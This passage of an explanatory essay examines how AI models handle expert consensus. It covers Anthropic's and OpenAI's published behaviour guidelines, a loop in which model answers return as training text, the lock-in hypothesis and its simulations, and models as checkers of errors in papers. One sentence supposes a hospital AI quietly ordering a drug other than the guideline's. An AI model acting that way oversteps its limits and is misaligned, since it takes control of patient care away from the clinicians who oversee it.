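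The two essays are compatible. If experts are right on 97 of 100 disputed questions, a model that always repeats them will be right 97 times, which is better than most people do. But by repeating the experts' three errors, it may also help those errors last longer.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means contradicting official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to" and counts being deliberately vague to avoid controversy as dishonest. These rules would matter, for example, with the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism.

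Other passages, however, favor restraint. Anthropic notes that Claude talks to a very large number of people, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid making their views more alike. It also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them. Together, the passages come closest to recommending that a model state the consensus and the level of confidence behind it, and that it may add its own assessment when it has good grounds.

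Anthropic's rules for Claude are stricter about actions than about statements. Anthropic wants Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour and to raise concerns before acting on them, because a chain of plausible steps can lead a model to a harmful conclusion. An AI system that orders a hospital's drugs could say that it doubts the guideline, but it should not quietly order something else. Operators can switch off balanced answers, for example for debate practice, but they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

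OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* a formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and be objective by default. The *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, so how a product presents a dispute may depend partly on who configured it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A model needs the guidance on premises when a user asks why scientists have abandoned a theory that scientists still accept.

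Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour, and Anthropic says Claude may fall short of them. Both companies have built tests of how well their models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI has since revised that document in August and, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), again in October. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested. Anthropic's Constitutional Adherence evaluation covers honesty and calibration, among other things, according to third-party notes titled *Claude’s Constitution*.

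A good overall score on either would not show that a model departs from an official position when, and only when, the evidence requires it. To test that, researchers would need to give the model disputes that later evidence has settled, some in the experts' favor and some against them, along with only what was known beforehand. The results on ordinary calibration, from the UNESCO and UCL study and from Igoe and colleagues, are not encouraging. The instructions are fairly clear, but there is little sign yet that models can follow them on the questions where it matters most.

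### How answers return as training text

The costs above treat each answer separately, but a popular model's answers also affect what people write next, which is what later models learn from. The loop runs like this:

1. A model learns the majority view and gives it as an answer.
2. Some readers come to believe it or grow surer of it, and some use the model to write articles and summaries.
3. Their writing goes online. People also rate the model's answers, and tend to prefer those that match what they now believe.
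4. Developers train the next model on the writing and the ratings.

An earlier example had 10,000 texts supporting an old view and researchers publishing 500 texts a year for a new one. The new view drew level after 20 years. Now add 500 texts a year that people write with a model's help. If those texts give each view in proportion to its current share of the literature, the new view's share after t years is

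1 − 1/√(1 + t/10)

and it reaches half after 30 years. If the added texts all repeat the majority view, it never gets there, because both sides grow by 500 a year. A model that reports a minority view in proportion to its support therefore slows the correction, while one that leaves it out can stop it altogether. (Developers can weaken the effect by giving less weight to text written with a model, if they can identify it.)

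Asking several models doesn't help much if they learned from the same text. Five advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong in one case in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they share every mistake. Real models fall somewhere between, so a user who gets the same answer from three chatbots has less confirmation than it seems.

Following a model's advice can also reduce the evidence available to correct it. If every clinic follows a model's mistaken advice to prescribe drug B instead of drug A, nobody collects the results on drug A that would expose the mistake.

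### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could fix a population on a false belief that later evidence can hardly shift, and gives geocentrism as an example of such a belief.

In one mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and tell an AI their current estimates. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what that person said earlier. People therefore count their own opinions twice, the AI learns the inflated opinions, and the next report inflates them further.

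With N − 1 people, let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. A trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

r = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If r is 0.9, each measurement eventually counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times. People become too confident, but the group still settles on the truth because every measurement is overcounted equally. If r is 1.1, the earliest measurements keep gaining weight. After 50 trips, they count about 117 times as much as a new one (1.1⁵⁰), and the group becomes certain of whatever value those early measurements happened to give. Qiu and colleagues prove that when r is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the true value.

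With 100 people, r exceeds 1 when each side trusts the other more than a tenth as much as it trusts itself. That threshold is low, but the AI probably gives each person less weight as the number of people grows. If training simply averages users' views, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and r equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Many people might well do so on scientific questions, because they have no evidence of their own.

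The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, playing members of the public. Another copy played an authority who read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. The opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and were on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs.

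This shows that the loop can produce agreement without any evidence. But the set-up makes agreement likely, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and language models are easily swayed anyway. The agents also received no facts that could have countered this. Qiu and colleagues want to add such facts, which is the addition that matters most for science.

The researchers also analysed WildChat, a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, to measure how varied the users' own messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for differences between individuals, found effects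 in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically clear.

The downward turns in variety are interesting but far from lock-in. People can write about fewer topics without their beliefs becoming more alike, and variety would also fall if everyone dropped the same false idea. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed on the same dates. They call the evidence early-stage, which seems right.

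### Phlogiston and oxygen

People can also stay divided while they are in contact. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute among eighteenth-century chemists over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and so should get lighter, or take up oxygen, and so should get heavier. The simulated chemists were simple programs that applied Bayes' rule, not language models. They had beliefs both about what each theory predicts and about which theory the evidence favours.

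In the simulated world, things got heavier when they burned. Eight chemists saw only this change in weight. Another eight saw only how much gas was taken up, and the oxygen and phlogiston theories predict the same average for that. When the two groups shared their predictions but not which theory they favoured, the weight group came to favour oxygen and the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups chose oxygen.

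The gas group's mistake is a little artificial. Its data barely distinguished between the theories, and it probably leaned toward phlogiston because the researchers' version of that theory predicts gas uptake slightly more precisely. But real specialists also tend to see one kind of data, and a theory's small advantages can add up in the same way.

In another experiment, 24 chemists first saw things get lighter and came to favour phlogiston. The world then changed so that things got heavier, but only four chemists could see this clearly. The other 20 switched to oxygen when everyone shared which theory they favoured. When everyone kept their preference private, the 20 had not fully switched by the end of the run. Sharing only predictions made them slower to change than not communicating at all.

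This seems to contradict the lock-in model, in which passing on conclusions causes the trouble, but the agents combine those conclusions differently. Hallgren and colleagues had each chemist average its support for a theory with its neighbours' support, so an opinion didn't gain weight by being repeated. In the lock-in model, people add the AI's opinion to their own as if it were new evidence. A language model can help its users avoid that by saying what its confidence rests on. If it says its view comes from the same three trials the user has already read, the user has no reason to count them again.

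The simulation also supports one detail of the policy of giving the consensus with its confidence, which is that a model should say which theory the evidence favours. A model that only explains what two theories predict leaves out the information that changed the chemists' minds. Hallgren and colleagues worry that language models may leave this out, or may fit everything they read into one account and not notice when a rival explains it better. They didn't test any language models, and they gave their chemists both theories from the start, so the simulation doesn't show how well anyone would find a theory that nobody has proposed.

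### Models as finders of errors

Models could also shorten the time that errors last, because they can check far more papers than a person can. In 2024, researchers studying flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils multiplied a safe daily dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. People's estimated exposure therefore looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of it. The mistake prompted volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for similar errors in other papers.

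*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Someone checking its reports would have read about 16 for each known error, though some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

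Bianchi and colleagues, in *To Err Is Human* (2025), got much better results with a checker built on GPT-5. They ran it on published AI papers and looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures. Experts reviewed 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor. This figure isn't directly comparable with Son and colleagues' figure, because Bianchi and colleagues accepted any real mistake while Son and colleagues looked for particular serious ones. Together, though, the results suggest that models find minor slips more reliably than serious faults.

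Overturning a consensus usually takes more than finding slips within individual papers, because the contradiction lies between papers. The evidence from 2026 on whether models can help with this is mixed. Even the strongest models in the UNESCO and UCL study often misjudged which way new evidence pointed, and the models in Thelwall's test missed most retractions. But the probabilities from one of Igoe and colleagues' specially trained models led to a much more informative first experiment than any commercial model chose. This is some evidence that models could point researchers to the measurement that would settle a dispute, even if the models can't settle it themselves.

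The history of astronomy contains the kind of contradiction that such a tool ought to catch. Horrocks's observation of the Moon covering the Pleiades conflicted with the star widths that other astronomers went on using. A program that had access to both texts and reported the conflict could have weakened the best argument against a moving Earth well before Halley did. A model that had learned to give only the consensus would probably have treated Horrocks's observation as a mistake.
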